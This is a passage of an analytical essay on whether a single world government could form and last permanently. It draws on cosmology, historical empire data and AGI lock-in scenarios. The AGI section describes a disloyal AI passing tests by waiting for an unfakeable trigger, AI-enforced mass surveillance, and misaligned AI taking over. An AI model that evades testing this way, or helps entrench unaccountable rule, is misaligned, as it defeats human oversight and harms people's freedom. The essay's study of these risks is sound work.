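The same formula applies to anything a singleton would eliminate, such as a border or an alliance. If unification has a rate of 1.35 in ten thousand per year, a singleton is 50% likely within about 5,100 years and 99% likely within about 34,000. A border then has only a 1% chance of still mattering after 34,000 years, unless it affects which singleton forms or what that singleton is like. At a higher rate of unification, most of the present political map would stop mattering sooner.

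Tarsney doesn't settle on a value for r, and considers rates from one in a hundred per year down to one in 10^20 or lower. The annual chance of unification might be just as uncertain. If someone spread their credence evenly over the powers of ten in that range, a singleton would have about a 40% chance of forming within a billion years and about a 68% chance before the last stars burn out in about 100 trillion years, even with no competing outcomes. A hundred thousand times as much time adds only 28 percentage points, because much of their credence is on rates so low that a singleton probably wouldn't form even in 100 trillion years.

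### Many singletons and no single one

A civilisation that waits for the last stars to burn out will, by then, have long been unable to reach most of the universe. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) gives a radius of about 16.5 billion light years, measured at today's distances, for the region that anything leaving Earth today could ever reach. This region contains about 20 billion galaxies, and about three of them move permanently out of reach every year because the expansion of space is accelerating.

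After about 150 billion years, nothing will be able to leave the Local Group, which consists of the Milky Way and the 54 other galaxies bound to it by gravity. Other groups will become isolated at around the same time. Ord calls the time before this the era of connection and the time after the era of isolation. Any single authority over many galaxy groups would have to form and govern during the era of connection. If its chance of forming were one in a hundred billion per year, and distance were no obstacle during that era, it would have a 78% chance of forming by the era's end.

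But distance is an obstacle much earlier. An expedition that wants to return, or even to report back, can travel only half as far as one that never looks back. The farthest points from which it could do so form a sphere with an eighth of the volume. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, works out what this means for a civilisation that settles every galaxy it can reach. If the frontier advances at a speed v, as a fraction of the speed of light, the share of the final territory that can ever send a signal home is

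1 / (1 + v)^3.

The share of settled galaxies that could signal home is one half if expansion proceeds at 26% of light speed, and one eighth near light speed. Slower expansion keeps a larger share in contact but settles far fewer galaxies. At a tenth of light speed, 75% of the settled galaxies could signal home, but the total number settled would be only a thousandth of the number at light speed.

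Even colonies that can signal home will be able to exchange only a limited number of messages with it. Olson calculates that the Milky Way and NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group, could exchange about 2,770 messages before cosmic expansion cuts them off, counting each reply as a separate message. For the Milky Way and the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, the number is about 70. A government could send its laws with the settlers, but it could never learn whether the most distant settlers were obeying them.

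Colonies that can never signal home can't threaten the home government's supremacy, so they don't stop it from being a singleton. But the home galaxy may be in contact with a second galaxy, and the second with a third that can never be in contact with the first. Neighbouring rulers' domains can therefore overlap until the galaxies eventually become isolated from one another, and before then there may be no natural boundary around the set of powers that would have to unite.

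Ord warns that cosmologists could still revise their standard model. If the universe's expansion doesn't keep accelerating, these limits may not apply. If the limits do apply, the absorbing-state argument has to be made separately for each group. Each group has a great deal of time in which to unite, and a disaster in one can no longer spread to the others. Suppose a million isolated groups are still divided, and each has a one-in-ten-trillion chance of uniting each year. By the time the last stars burn out, nearly all will have their own singleton, but about 45 will still be divided.

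## Would a singleton last once it had formed?

On a strict reading of Bostrom's definition, premise 3 is almost automatically true, because only a government that can last counts as a singleton. No singleton in this sense has ever existed. A world government in the ordinary sense, with an army and a tax office, may be comparatively easy to establish, but it can fall like any other government.

The absorbing-state argument goes wrong if it uses the chance of an ordinary world government forming but assumes the permanence in the full definition of a singleton. Suppose a world government has a 1% chance per century of forming, and one in ten such governments would become secure enough to count as a singleton before falling. The rate to use with premise 3 is then 0.1% per century, which makes the expected wait ten times longer. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and the true share could be one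 in two or one in a million.

Permanence also requires a very low *exit rate*, the chance per period that a unified order breaks up if it has lasted until then. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the exit rate has to average less than about one in 1.4 million per year. For a trillion years, it has to be a million times lower. The oldest human institutions have lasted a few thousand years at most, so they can't show whether such rates are possible.

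### How AGI could keep an institution in power

The Forethought report by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman makes the most detailed case for permanence. They imagine an institution that already dominates the world militarily and economically and aims to stay dominant, and they ask whether AGI would enable it to do so.

The institution first needs a lasting record of its purpose. A written constitution is an imperfect record because nobody can ask its dead authors about a case they didn't foresee. An AGI could discuss thousands of possible cases with the founders while they were alive, and later generations could consult it a million years later. A *whole-brain emulation*, a working software copy of a person's brain, would let them consult the founders themselves.

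Computers can correct errors in digital copies. Suppose each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of getting a particular bit wrong between checks, and the computer resets all three to whatever the majority holds. The majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. With eleven copies, it is wrong less than once in two billion checks. Repeating each part of a calculation protects it in the same way, and the redundancy needed grows slowly with the number of steps, so a calculation of 10^24 steps needs only about twice as much as one of 10^12.

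Errors in copies stored in the same building wouldn't be independent if a meteor hit it, so the institution would also keep copies all over the Earth and eventually on other planets. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten civilisation mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight for years. AI systems that ran on nuclear power wouldn't need the sunlight.

The institution also needs staff who won't betray it. AGI systems could replace human soldiers and officials, who have aims of their own, but only if researchers solve the *alignment problem* of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their designers intend. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that a dominant institution would face an easier version of this problem than competing developers. It would need systems of only about human ability and could ban more capable rivals, so it could use slow and expensive methods. If alignment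 fails, they expect misaligned AI systems to end up ruling the world, rather than a return to ordinary human politics.

Even a loyal AGI might change as it learns. It could reason its way to a different goal even if error correction kept its stored goal intact. When a hard case came up, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original AGI, tell it only what it needed to know, and ask for a ruling. To check that the briefing hadn't determined the answer, the institution could give several copies the same information in different orders and have them compare conclusions. Systems that needed long experience for their jobs would work under less experienced supervisors, and testers would put copies of these systems through simulated crises.

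A disloyal system might beat these tests by waiting for a signal that the testers can't fake. For example, it could behave well until it saw the factors of some enormous number, which are easy to check but very hard to find. The three authors would closely supervise any system that received such an input, and they hope that better tools will let supervisors read its intentions directly. As a last resort, the institution could forbid whatever lines of thought caused drift, even if this ended progress in philosophy or technology.

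Finally, the institution has to stop anyone else from becoming strong enough to challenge it. At the extreme, it could assign one AGI to watch each person. In 2022, renting computing power roughly equal to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour. Watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, or seven times world output. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, and after thirty years at the slowest rate the annual cost would be about $3 trillion. Much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as it prevented weapons of mass destruction, rival powers and unauthorised departures into space. The authors are mainly uncertain about hacking, which might do worldwide damage when so much power is in one place.

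Together, these measures would deal with the main reasons governments have fallen in the past.

| Cause of past collapses | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Spain's conquest of the Aztec empire | No foreign powers are left |
| Ageing and death of leaders | Reforms after Stalin and Mao died | AGI systems don't age, and medicine might stop people from ageing |
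| New technology that favours new values | The printing press, which helped Protestantism spread | Technological maturity, or a lead too large for any invention to overturn |
| Rebellion | Coups that the army joins or tolerates | Loyal AGI soldiers and officials |

Unifying the world under one government removes only the threat of foreign intervention. Removing the other threats requires AGI or something close to it, so a world government without AGI would still be exposed to coups, unreliable successors and new ideas.

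Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call their arguments about storing values and suppressing rivals solid. They are somewhat less certain about alignment and drift, where they know of no credible objection to total stability but can't rule out every source of change. They are most confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, since it could do so by stopping all progress. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and they consider a probability of at least 20% fairly robust. These figures are for whether such stability is feasible, so the chance that somebody will correctly build an institution that achieves it must be lower.

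Their exceptions are the end of usable resources, unexpected events that affect the whole universe and, above all, alien civilisations, which might be stronger than ours at first contact. The models they cite suggest that we won't encounter one for billions of years. Robin Hanson expects competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, and concludes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), his review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, that "forever just isn't at issue". Contact could end a singleton without a battle, since a government with independent rivals within reach is no longer a singleton. But a singleton that ruled its whole galaxy group when the era of isolation began would never meet outsiders again.

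### Lock-in escape velocity

A singleton that is secure for only a decade when it forms could still last for a trillion years. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill imagines the leaders of a new world government who will very probably stay in power for ten years. They use that time to make it very likely that they can rule for another twenty, then use those twenty to secure the next forty. Leaders who can keep this up have reached what he calls *lock-in escape velocity*.

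Whether a singleton lasts forever depends on how quickly its risk of losing power falls. Suppose the risk is 10% in its first period of rule and halves in each later period. Its chance of surviving every period is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × ..., or about 81%. If the risk stays at 10%, the singleton has no chance of lasting forever.

In MacAskill's example, each spell is also twice as long as the one before. The doubling helps a great deal but doesn't produce permanence by itself.

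| Risk of losing power | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | 1 million years | 1 trillion years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in every ten-year spell | 0.003% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% in every spell, with each spell twice as long as the last | 50% | 18% | 2% | 0% |
| 10% at first, halving each spell, with each spell twice as long as the last | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |

If each spell is twice as long as the one before but just as risky overall, the yearly risk keeps shrinking, yet the government still falls eventually. For it to last forever, the leaders have to be more confident about each spell than they were about the shorter one before it.

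More than half of the total risk in the successful case comes in the first spell, when the singleton is still much like an ordinary world government. By the time it has the security that Bostrom's definition requires, it has already survived most of that risk.

Leaders would have reasons to start making their institutions stable early. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that AGI could speed up technological and social change so much that people in power would see many upheavals within a single lifetime. Even leaders who cared only about their own safety would then want unusually stable institutions. Once they had built the necessary monitoring and enforcement, extending stability much further might take little extra effort. They could also put off deciding which values to make permanent.

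### Decay and drift

Escape velocity requires the exit rate to fall with age, but Hanson thinks many large systems get worse as they get older. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he gives software as an example. Programmers add features and adapt a program to new machines, and these changes make once-separate parts depend on one another. Further changes become harder and harder, until somebody writes a replacement from scratch. Legal systems become tangled similarly, though rulers occasionally simplify them, as Justinian did with Roman law. Hanson also cites a 2023 study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues as evidence that ancient states decayed with time.

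Firms are a partial exception, since older ones grow more slowly but don't seem to die at a higher rate. This still counts against permanence, because even a constant death rate makes an eventual fall certain.

Decay might leave a singleton poor and inflexible for a very long time without ending it, though. People can replace a bad program with a new one, and customers can leave a stagnant firm for its competitors, but people under a singleton have no alternative. Bostrom points out that no rival can overtake or invade a bad singleton, its people can't emigrate, and no more successful society exists to inspire reform.

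Reloading an AGI judge from its original copy doesn't simplify the laws and programs that have grown up around it. Their complexity would still make the singleton more likely to fail when something unexpected happened. Hanson asks whether keeping global institutions simple and modular would be enough to prevent decay, but leaves the question open.

Hanson has also described a world government that might last. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he writes that a world government of any existing kind probably wouldn't survive for long, because governments of these kinds seem to become less competent and accountable as they grow. He makes an exception for *futarchy*, his proposal that people choose measurable goals and betting markets identify the policies most likely to achieve them. A futarchy whose goal was to preserve itself might be very good at preventing rivals from arising, even while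 its population dwindled toward extinction.

In his 2022 review of MacAskill, Hanson also questions whether immortal rulers would keep the same values. Cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values often change a great deal, and software often changes just as much even though it never ages. Hanson doubts that designers could confine an AGI's values to a separate, unchanging part of it. This is a serious objection to the idea that today's values could govern the far future, but the absorbing-state argument doesn't need fixed values. A world government that was Buddhist for a million years and libertarian for the next million would be a singleton throughout. Changing values threaten a singleton only if its parts' values diverge or it stops wanting to rule.

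A singleton's parts might well diverge if advanced AI resembles an economy more than a single mind. Tomasik thinks it plausible that AGI will be a society of interacting systems with no overall goal. Nobody could preserve such a society's goals by storing them somewhere safe, because they would depend on how all the parts interacted. AI systems are also much easier to edit than human brains, so goals could change faster than they do now. But Tomasik notes that easy editing might also let a central government remove rebellious impulses from its digital subjects, whereas past totalitarian states had to rely on force and propaganda.

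An AI system could also corrupt its goals while improving itself. Tomasik quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that a system that doesn't prove its changes correct is certain to go wrong over a billion changes, because each one carries a risk of error. If the risk is one in a million per change, the chance of making a billion changes without an error is practically zero. If the risk is one in a billion, the chance is about 37%, and a 99% chance requires a risk of about one in a hundred billion. Yudkowsky wants the system to prove that every change is safe. Tomasik doubts that this will be feasible, because AGI will most likely come from learning systems that are often impossible to interpret.

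A singleton could also stop changing. Tomasik expects the pressure for rapid self-improvement to be especially strong when several AGI systems compete, and a singleton has no competitors. If it makes a thousand changes and then stops, a risk of one in a million per change adds up to only 0.1%. But if it stops too early, it may be unable to leave the Earth before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable.

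If a singleton settles other star systems, colonies too far apart to consult one another will have to interpret the same goals separately. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest storing the same procedure in every colony for resolving any differences when colonies meet. That could work if the colonies have drifted only in how they pursue their goals, but a colony whose goals have changed might ignore the procedure.

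### Despotism and succession

Immanuel Kant gave an older reason to doubt that a world government would last. In *Toward Perpetual Peace*, he wrote that laws lose their force as a government's range expands, and that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. Part of this worry is about size. As Fang argues in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* (2024), Kant's doubts about governing so large a territory came from limited historical experience, and technology could overcome the problem. For example, a government with AGI could use copies of the same AI official in every town.

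Fang thinks Kant's deeper worry was despotism. People lose interest in politics when it is remote from their own lives, so fewer of them resist abuses of power. States with rivals must also allow some freedom, because they need trade and industry to stay strong, but the rulers of a world state don't face that pressure. Other scholars read Kant differently. Pauline Kleingeld, for example, thinks he objected only to creating a world state by violence.

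On Fang's reading, Kant had good grounds to expect despotism but weaker grounds to expect anarchy. Indifferent citizens are unlikely to revolt, and the lack of rivals that lets rulers become despots also leaves nobody to conquer them. Wendt gives a better reason to expect an empire to break up, since he thinks its subjects will keep struggling for recognition. But even a determined struggle might fail against an army of loyal machines. MacAskill thinks a dictator with AGI might not need to suppress anyone, because most of the population could be AI systems designed to support the regime.

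The history of totalitarian states also suggests that misery alone doesn't bring governments down. In *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Bryan Caplan points out that communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions. Both men ruled until they died. Reform began when conditions were comparatively good, under new leaders who were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Nazi Germany fell only because foreign armies defeated it.

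Caplan concludes that a totalitarian state needs reliable successors but can't easily produce them while freer countries exist. Officials who see the outside world start to lose faith in their own system. If the state cuts itself off, it can't borrow new ideas, falls behind and eventually becomes easy to conquer. A totalitarian world government would face neither problem. It could stagnate safely, and stagnation might make it more stable, since a rule against all change is easier to follow than a rule against dangerous change.

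A singleton would still have to choose successors. Caplan thinks better surveillance of the public would do little to preserve it, because the real threat comes from secret sceptics within the party. Brain scans or genetic tests might find them, and successions would be rare if leaders lived longer. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who uploads his mind and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

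Longer life alone may matter less than Caplan suggests. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention an analysis in which Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. But most dictators also have foreign enemies and human generals, and a singleton might have neither.

Caplan gives a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. He would raise this to 25% if the number of countries fell to one, and lower it to 0.1% if the number didn't fall. These figures imply at most a 20% chance that the world will come under one government in that time, because 25% of anything larger would be more than 5%. Yet he also writes that world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. If "likely" means more than 50%, his overall figure should be above 12.5%.

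His 25% leaves out world governments that last without becoming totalitarian, so it does not measure how durable world government would be in general. A thousand years is also short by the standards of the absorbing-state argument. If a government has an even chance of lasting a thousand years and its exit rate is constant, its chance of lasting ten thousand is only about one in a thousand.

Even so, Caplan's account suggests how a fragile world government could become a durable one. He expects any world government to start as a democracy, but sees at least a modest chance that it would later turn totalitarian. If it did, no free countries would remain to undermine it. A world government might change form several times without breaking up, until it reached a form that lasted.

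In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, 80,000 Hours considers permanent totalitarian rule not particularly likely, because a regime would have to overcome technical problems as well as resistance from its citizens and the rest of the world. Resistance from the rest of the world makes a singleton harder to form, but it can't bring down a government that already rules everyone.

### A singleton that gives up power

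A singleton might also choose to end. It could have the power to stay supreme without wanting to do so for ever, so permanence doesn't quite follow even on the strict reading. MacAskill allows that a world dictator might later cede power. A democratic world republic might vote to split into independent states. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman include this exception in their central claim that AGI-based institutions could pursue their values until something external stopped them or their values implied that they should stop.

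The three authors also see a case for an institution that can be changed only in a few approved ways, such as through democratic votes and moral reflection. It would probably be a much better singleton to live under than one that nobody could change, but it isn't an absorbing state if voters can dissolve it. The founders could forbid dissolution, but they would then be deciding for everyone who lived after them.

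Bostrom suggests a milder kind of division, in which a good singleton deliberately maintains different societies within its borders. People in a badly run region could then see that others were doing better, which would restore some of the outside examples that Caplan values. These divisions would also bring back some of the danger to the singleton, since regions with their own governments and loyalties might try to become independent.

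If a singleton broke itself up, it could leave AGI systems behind to stop the new states from conquering one another or merging. If those systems did nothing else, the singleton would have ended, and the division that replaced it would be permanent, unlike the one that came before.

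## What follows if a singleton can fall?

If a singleton can break up, the world may unite and divide many times. In the simplest model of this, a divided world unites at a rate a per century, and a united one breaks up at an exit rate b. The world can't unite twice without breaking up in between, so over a long time the two events happen equally often. The share of time spent divided, multiplied by a, therefore equals the share spent united, multiplied by b. That makes the united share

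a / (a + b).

If a divided world has a 1% chance per century of uniting under a singleton, and a singleton has a 4% chance per century of falling, then division lasts 100 centuries on average and unity lasts 25, so the world is united a fifth of the time in the long run.

| Centuries elapsed | Has united at least once | Is united now |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 8% |
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 459 | 99% | 20% |

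Unification is as certain as before, but it is no longer the final state. At any given time in the very distant future, this world has a four-in-five chance of being divided.

Only the ratio between the two rates affects the long-run share. If b is a hundred times smaller than a, the world is united 99% of the time, even though every singleton eventually falls. So premise 3 is stricter than necessary if the conclusion is only that the far future will be mostly united. The less often singletons form, the longer they have to last to reach a given share. If the chance of unification is 1% per century, they have to last a million years on average for the world to be united 99% of the time. If the chance is one in a million per century, they have to last about ten billion years.

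The rates at which singletons form and collapse could also change over time. If both rates decline so fast that their sums over all future time are finite, the world eventually stops switching, and it may stop with or without a singleton.

### A model of rising and falling empires

In *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State* (2013), the economists Levine and Modica derive a similar pattern from wars over land. In their simplest case, two societies compete for a fixed number of units of land, and at most one unit changes hands in each period. A society's strength is its land multiplied by its state power, the force it can raise from each unit of land. Outsiders, such as raiders from beyond a desert or a sea, can interfere in the region but are safe from attack.

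How safe a society is depends on its force ratio:

(outsiders' strength + its own strength) / (outsiders' strength + its rival's strength).

Below some threshold, the society loses a unit of land with an ordinary probability p. Above the threshold, the probability drops to

p × ε^(force ratio − threshold),

where ε is a small number that measures how often luck beats superior force.

While both societies hold land, each is as likely to gain the next unit as to lose it, so the border moves at random until one side holds all the land. The loser then has to win a foothold against the strength of the whole region, which is much harder. Periods of division therefore tend to be short, and periods of hegemony long. Greater strength helps a state mainly by making its hegemony harder to break.

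A sufficiently strong hegemony is an absorbing state if ε is zero, because luck can then never overcome a large enough advantage. With any ε above zero, every hegemony eventually falls.

A small example shows how much the outsiders matter. Suppose there are ten units of land and two equally powerful societies, with ε equal to one tenth and a threshold force ratio of five.

| Outsiders' strength, as a share of the hegemon's | Time under hegemony |
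|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.99% |
| 17% | 96% |
| 20% | 69% |
| 25% or more | 18% |

When outsiders are strong, hegemony has no special advantage. Ten units can be divided between two societies in eleven ways, and in two of these one society has everything, which gives the 18% figure.

Levine and Modica extend the model to many societies with changing behaviour. When outsiders are weak and luck matters little, the society with the greatest state power is hegemon almost all the time. Such hegemonies are not especially good places to live, because officials build up force to collect taxes, and the most powerful states tax more heavily than would be best for their people. A hegemony of this kind falls most easily to what they call a barbarian horde, a society that is very strong for a while because its members ignore their own interests, as the followers of Alexander the Great and Genghis Khan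 did. Sooner or later the warriors or their descendants come to prefer "jewelry" to "swords", and a more stable society takes over.

Strength isn't enough, though. In a companion article, *Anti-Malthus*, Levine and Modica (2013) show that the societies that win in the long run must also be willing to expand. A strong society that never tries to recover lost land loses its territory piece by piece. A singleton that let every discontented province leave, and never wanted any of them back, would have the same weakness.

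### How often empires broke up

Levine and Modica checked their model against the history of several regions. For three of them, they date each period of hegemony, which is enough to work out rough rates.

| Region | Years covered | Time under hegemony | Periods of division | Years of unity per break-up | Years of division per reunification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, from 221 BC | 2,234 | 72% | 5 | about 320 | about 125 |
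| Egypt, from 2686 BC | 1,617 | 87% | 2 | about 705 | about 100 |
| Persia, from 550 BC | 1,201 | 84% | 2 | about 505 | about 95 |

China, for instance, broke up five times in about 1,600 years of unity and reunified five times in 630 years of division. The rates are roughly 31% per century for break-up and 79% for reunification. A world that behaved like China would unite and divide more than two thousand times in a million years.

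These dates show when the region was united, regardless of who ruled it. The Mongol, Ming and Qing dynasties count as a single period of unity from 1279 to 1911, although the Ming and Qing each overthrew or replaced the dynasty before them. This suits the question about singletons, since a change of rulers needn't divide the world.

The rates are very uncertain. With five break-ups, the true rate could be anywhere from about a third of the estimate to a little over twice it. The choice of dates also biases the figures toward unity. Each series starts just after an empire took control, and the Egyptian and Persian ones end when the last empire fell. If those final collapses count as break-ups, Egypt had one about every 470 years of unity and Persia one about every 340, which is close to the Chinese figure. If the Chinese series began with the Warring States period, around 475 BC, the united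 share would drop from 72% to about 64%.

India and post-Roman Europe are the main exceptions, since neither was under one state for more than brief periods. Levine and Modica think strong outsiders explain both. England had about 8% of continental Europe's population, Scandinavia about 5%, and Central Asia about 5% of India's. England regularly joined continental wars on the weaker side. Mongolia had less than half a percent of China's population. These ratios fit the model, but the Mongols still conquered the whole of China, so population is a poor guide to the strength of outsiders. In the data, the conquest counts as the start of a new Chinese hegemony.

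Levine and Modica later estimated a smaller role for hegemony. In a chapter of Bisin and Federico's *The Handbook of Historical Economics* (2021), they find that hegemonies prevailed about 37% of the time in China, India and Europe over the two millennia before the industrial revolution, with the regions weighted roughly by population. They also compare a newer version of the theory with fifteen historical periods and find that it fits fourteen. But they judged for themselves whether outsiders and fortifications in each period were "strong" or "weak", which makes the fit less impressive.

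One of those judgements differs from their 2013 data, which counted the Song dynasty as a hegemony until 1127. The newer table treats the whole Song period as a balance of power with a rival state to the north. If the 2013 data had done the same, China would have been united 64% of the time, and the average period of division would have lasted about 200 years instead of 125.

### How empires fall

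In *Dynamics in stochastic evolutionary models*, Levine and Modica (2016) ask what a fall should look like if hegemonies "inevitably fall and eventually reappear". In their model, a hegemon faces many rebellions and defeats nearly all of them. The one that succeeds usually does so quickly, because a slow rebellion gives the hegemon time to recover. Several societies then fight over the land for a relatively long time, until one becomes strong enough to take the rest.

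One example is the end of the Qing dynasty. It survived a series of revolts between 1839 and 1910, one of which lasted fifteen years, and then fell in less than a year. Warlords, Nationalists, Communists and Japanese invaders fought over China for the next 35 years. Once the Communists controlled about a third of the population, they won only three years later.

By the same mathematics, an exit rate could be extremely low without being zero. Suppose a hegemony falls only if several unlikely setbacks happen in the same period, and each has about a 1% chance in any period. If two setbacks are enough, the hegemony lasts about 10,000 periods, and if it takes three, about a million. A modest increase in state power can therefore make a hegemony last a hundred times longer, if it means that three setbacks are needed instead of two.

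That depends on the setbacks being mostly bad luck. Complexity Science Hub's *The Qing Dynasty in China, after over 250 years, crumbled in 1912* describes a study that instead links the collapse to social pressures inside China, which the researchers think governments can relieve by planning ahead. If such pressures build up whenever a government neglects them, setbacks will tend to happen together, and an empire that could survive any one of them may be much less secure than multiplying their separate probabilities would suggest.

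### Terrain instead of outsiders

The physiologist and geographer Jared Diamond offered a rival explanation for why China was mostly united and Europe was not. He argued that mountains, forests and an indented coastline made Europe hard to conquer. Critics replied that China is more mountainous. More than 33% of its traditional farming area lies above 1,000 metres, compared with about 6% of Europe.

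*The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) tests the idea by dividing the world's land into 65,641 hexagons, each with a radius of 28 km, or about a day's walk. In the main simulations, which cover Eurasia from 1000 BC to AD 1500, every hexagon starts as an independent state. Fertile hexagons get into border conflicts more often. The winner of a war takes one hexagon, and hexagons on the edge of a state can break away.

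The chance of winning a war depends on each state's total productivity and on the terrain. On easy ground, a state with three times its enemy's productivity wins 75% of the time and loses 25%. On ground so difficult that two wars in three end without a conquest, the same state wins 25% of the time and loses about 8%. The stronger side is still favoured by three to one, but empires take longer to grow.

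In these simulations China tends to unite and Europe to stay divided, even without outsiders. The position of the mountains matters more than their number. Europe's mountains separate several regions of similar size, including Italy, Spain and France, while China's lie mostly to the south and west of one large plain. But Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues get the same contrast from farmland alone, because northern China has a single dominant area of productive land and Europe doesn't. The difference disappears only when they remove both effects.

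Levine and Modica object that theories about defensible terrain don't explain India. The simulations may account for India, because they also make conquest harder in hot climates, and most of the hot hexagons on their map are in India and Southeast Asia. They are less accurate for Africa and the Americas, where states formed more slowly than the model predicts. Terrain and outsiders could also both help explain Europe, which had the Alps as a barrier and the English as outsiders.

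The two explanations give different reasons to expect a united world. If outsiders keep regions divided, a world without outsiders should unite more easily and stay united longer. If the layout of the land matters instead, unification depends on whether one part of the world outweighs the rest and can reach it. The simulations can't be used to test this for the present-day world because they don't allow conquest across more than about 330 km of sea.

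### A world with no outsiders

A singleton by definition has no rivals within reach, so in Levine and Modica's first model the outsiders' strength would be zero. A rival with no land would then have no strength either, so the hegemon's force ratio would be infinite and its chance of losing land would be zero. A world hegemony would therefore be an absorbing state, even though every regional hegemony falls.

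This result would help the absorbing-state argument a great deal, but Levine and Modica don't draw it, and they assume throughout that outsiders have some strength. It follows only because the formula assigns no strength to a rival without land. Real rebels can start with the hegemon's own soldiers and weapons. The 2016 model also relies on an assumption, that every hegemony has some chance of losing land, which implies that a world hegemony would fall too. The theory therefore can't tell us whether a singleton would be permanent.

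The historical cases differ on how much outsiders matter. All three Persian empires in the data ended through wars with outside powers (Alexander, Rome and the Arabs), so Persia's record might have been much better without them. In China, invaders took the north in 1127 and foreign pressure weakened the Qing before 1911, but the other three break-ups came mainly from usurpers, rebels and warlords inside the country. Three break-ups in about 1,600 years of unity is one every 535 years. On that evidence, an empire without outsiders would last longer but would still be far from permanent.

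External enemies may also hold empires together. Turchin and Gavrilets (2009), in *Evolution of Complex Hierarchical Societies*, review the idea that large, hierarchical societies arose because warfare between groups favoured them. If people accept a distant government partly because it protects them from enemies, a singleton would lose that support as soon as it formed. Levine and Modica (2022), in *Survival of the Weakest*, reject the related claim that a threat from one direction explains Chinese unity, noting that India faced such a threat too and stayed divided. India's case is good evidence against the claim that a threat is enough to unite a region, but it doesn't show that a region would stay united without one.

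The lack of outsiders should also shorten periods of division. Levine and Modica (2017), in *Intervention and Peace*, argue that a war without outside intervention generally ends with the weaker side's defeat, whereas strong enough intervention can let both sides survive as hostile neighbours. In Korea, for example, American-led forces rescued the South in 1950 and China then rescued the North. In the later handbook chapter, they report that modern wars without intervention ended in about four or five years, while others lasted decades.

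However, their examples of wars without intervention include the two World Wars, and neither united the world. A coalition won each war, and several great powers remained. The world has no outsiders only when two blocs are left, because any third power that stays out of a war can act as an outsider to it. Levine and Modica hoped in 2013 that the United States would act as Eurasia's outsider, as England had for Europe. They also thought the oceans made a world hegemony by either the United States or China unlikely.

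A more general reason not to apply the Chinese rates to the world is that, according to Levine and Modica's 2022 paper, their model stops working in the sixteenth century, when European states began to conquer distant regions from safe bases. Still, the older record shows that unity over a large area can recur many times without becoming permanent.

### Trying again

The possibility that a singleton can fall doesn't necessarily defeat the absorbing-state argument, because some singletons may last far longer than others. Even if these durable singletons are rare and none is permanent, they can account for most of the time the world is united. Suppose nine out of ten singletons last for a century on average, and the tenth lasts for 1,000 centuries. If each period of division lasts 100 centuries, the world is united about half the time, and 99% of that time is under the durable kind. If every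 singleton were short-lived, the world would be united only 1% of the time.

The argument becomes stronger still if a few singletons do become permanent. Suppose each unification has a fixed chance q of doing so. Every failure is then followed by another attempt, and permanent unity is certain in the end, just as unification was. On average it takes 1/q unifications, and the expected wait is

1/(qa) + (1/q − 1)/b.

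The first part is the time spent divided before each unification, and the second is the time spent under singletons that fall. If q is 5% and the rates are again 1% and 4% per century, reaching a permanent singleton takes 20 unifications on average. The world spends 2,000 centuries divided and 475 under the 19 singletons that fall, for a total of about 250,000 years. Reaching a 99% chance of permanence takes 90 unifications and about 1.1 million years.

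Oddly, permanence comes sooner if the failures are shorter, because the world gets to try again. With the Chinese rates and the same q, the average wait is only about 8,600 years. (In practice, whatever made singletons fall so quickly might well make q smaller too.)

This repair replaces premise 3 with the much weaker claim that each new world government has some chance of lasting for ever, even if a typical one would not last.

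But a permanent singleton is eventually certain only if q, the chance that a given singleton becomes permanent, does not shrink too quickly from one attempt to the next. As with the hazard rates, the result depends on the sum of the chances over all attempts. If q starts at 5% and halves with each attempt, the chance that any singleton ever becomes permanent is only about 10%, however many times the world unites.

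After each collapse, q could rise or fall. Later founders could learn from earlier collapses and might inherit better technology. But people who had just escaped a world government might take precautions against the next one, or go where nobody could bring them back. Each collapse could also use up resources that a more durable government would need.

It is also possible that q has always been zero, for example because every large government eventually decays. Someone who thinks this is as likely as a fixed q of 5% should give permanent unity a 50% chance, even with unlimited time. If they saw 20 singletons form and fall, the chance would drop to about 26%.

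Civilisation must also last long enough for repeated attempts at unification. While the world is divided, permanent unity arrives at a rate of only q × a, so extinction or permanent division has far more time to happen first. In the earlier example, a singleton had a 50% chance of coming before either of those outcomes. If only one unification in twenty becomes permanent, and the world is otherwise perfectly safe while united, the chance of permanent unity is about 5%.

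Each collapse may bring dangers of its own. If a collapse has a probability d of ending civilisation, and nothing else can do so, the chance of reaching permanent unity is

q / (q + (1 − q)d).

With q at 5%, this is about 84% if one collapse in a hundred is fatal, 51% if one in twenty is, and 21% if one in five is. China recovered from all five of its break-ups, but none of the warlords who divided it had weapons that could kill everyone. The successors to a fallen world government might have such weapons, and they would have no neighbours to help them rebuild. A singleton that destroyed its most dangerous weapons and then dissolved by agreement would leave a much better chance of another attempt than one that ended in civil war.
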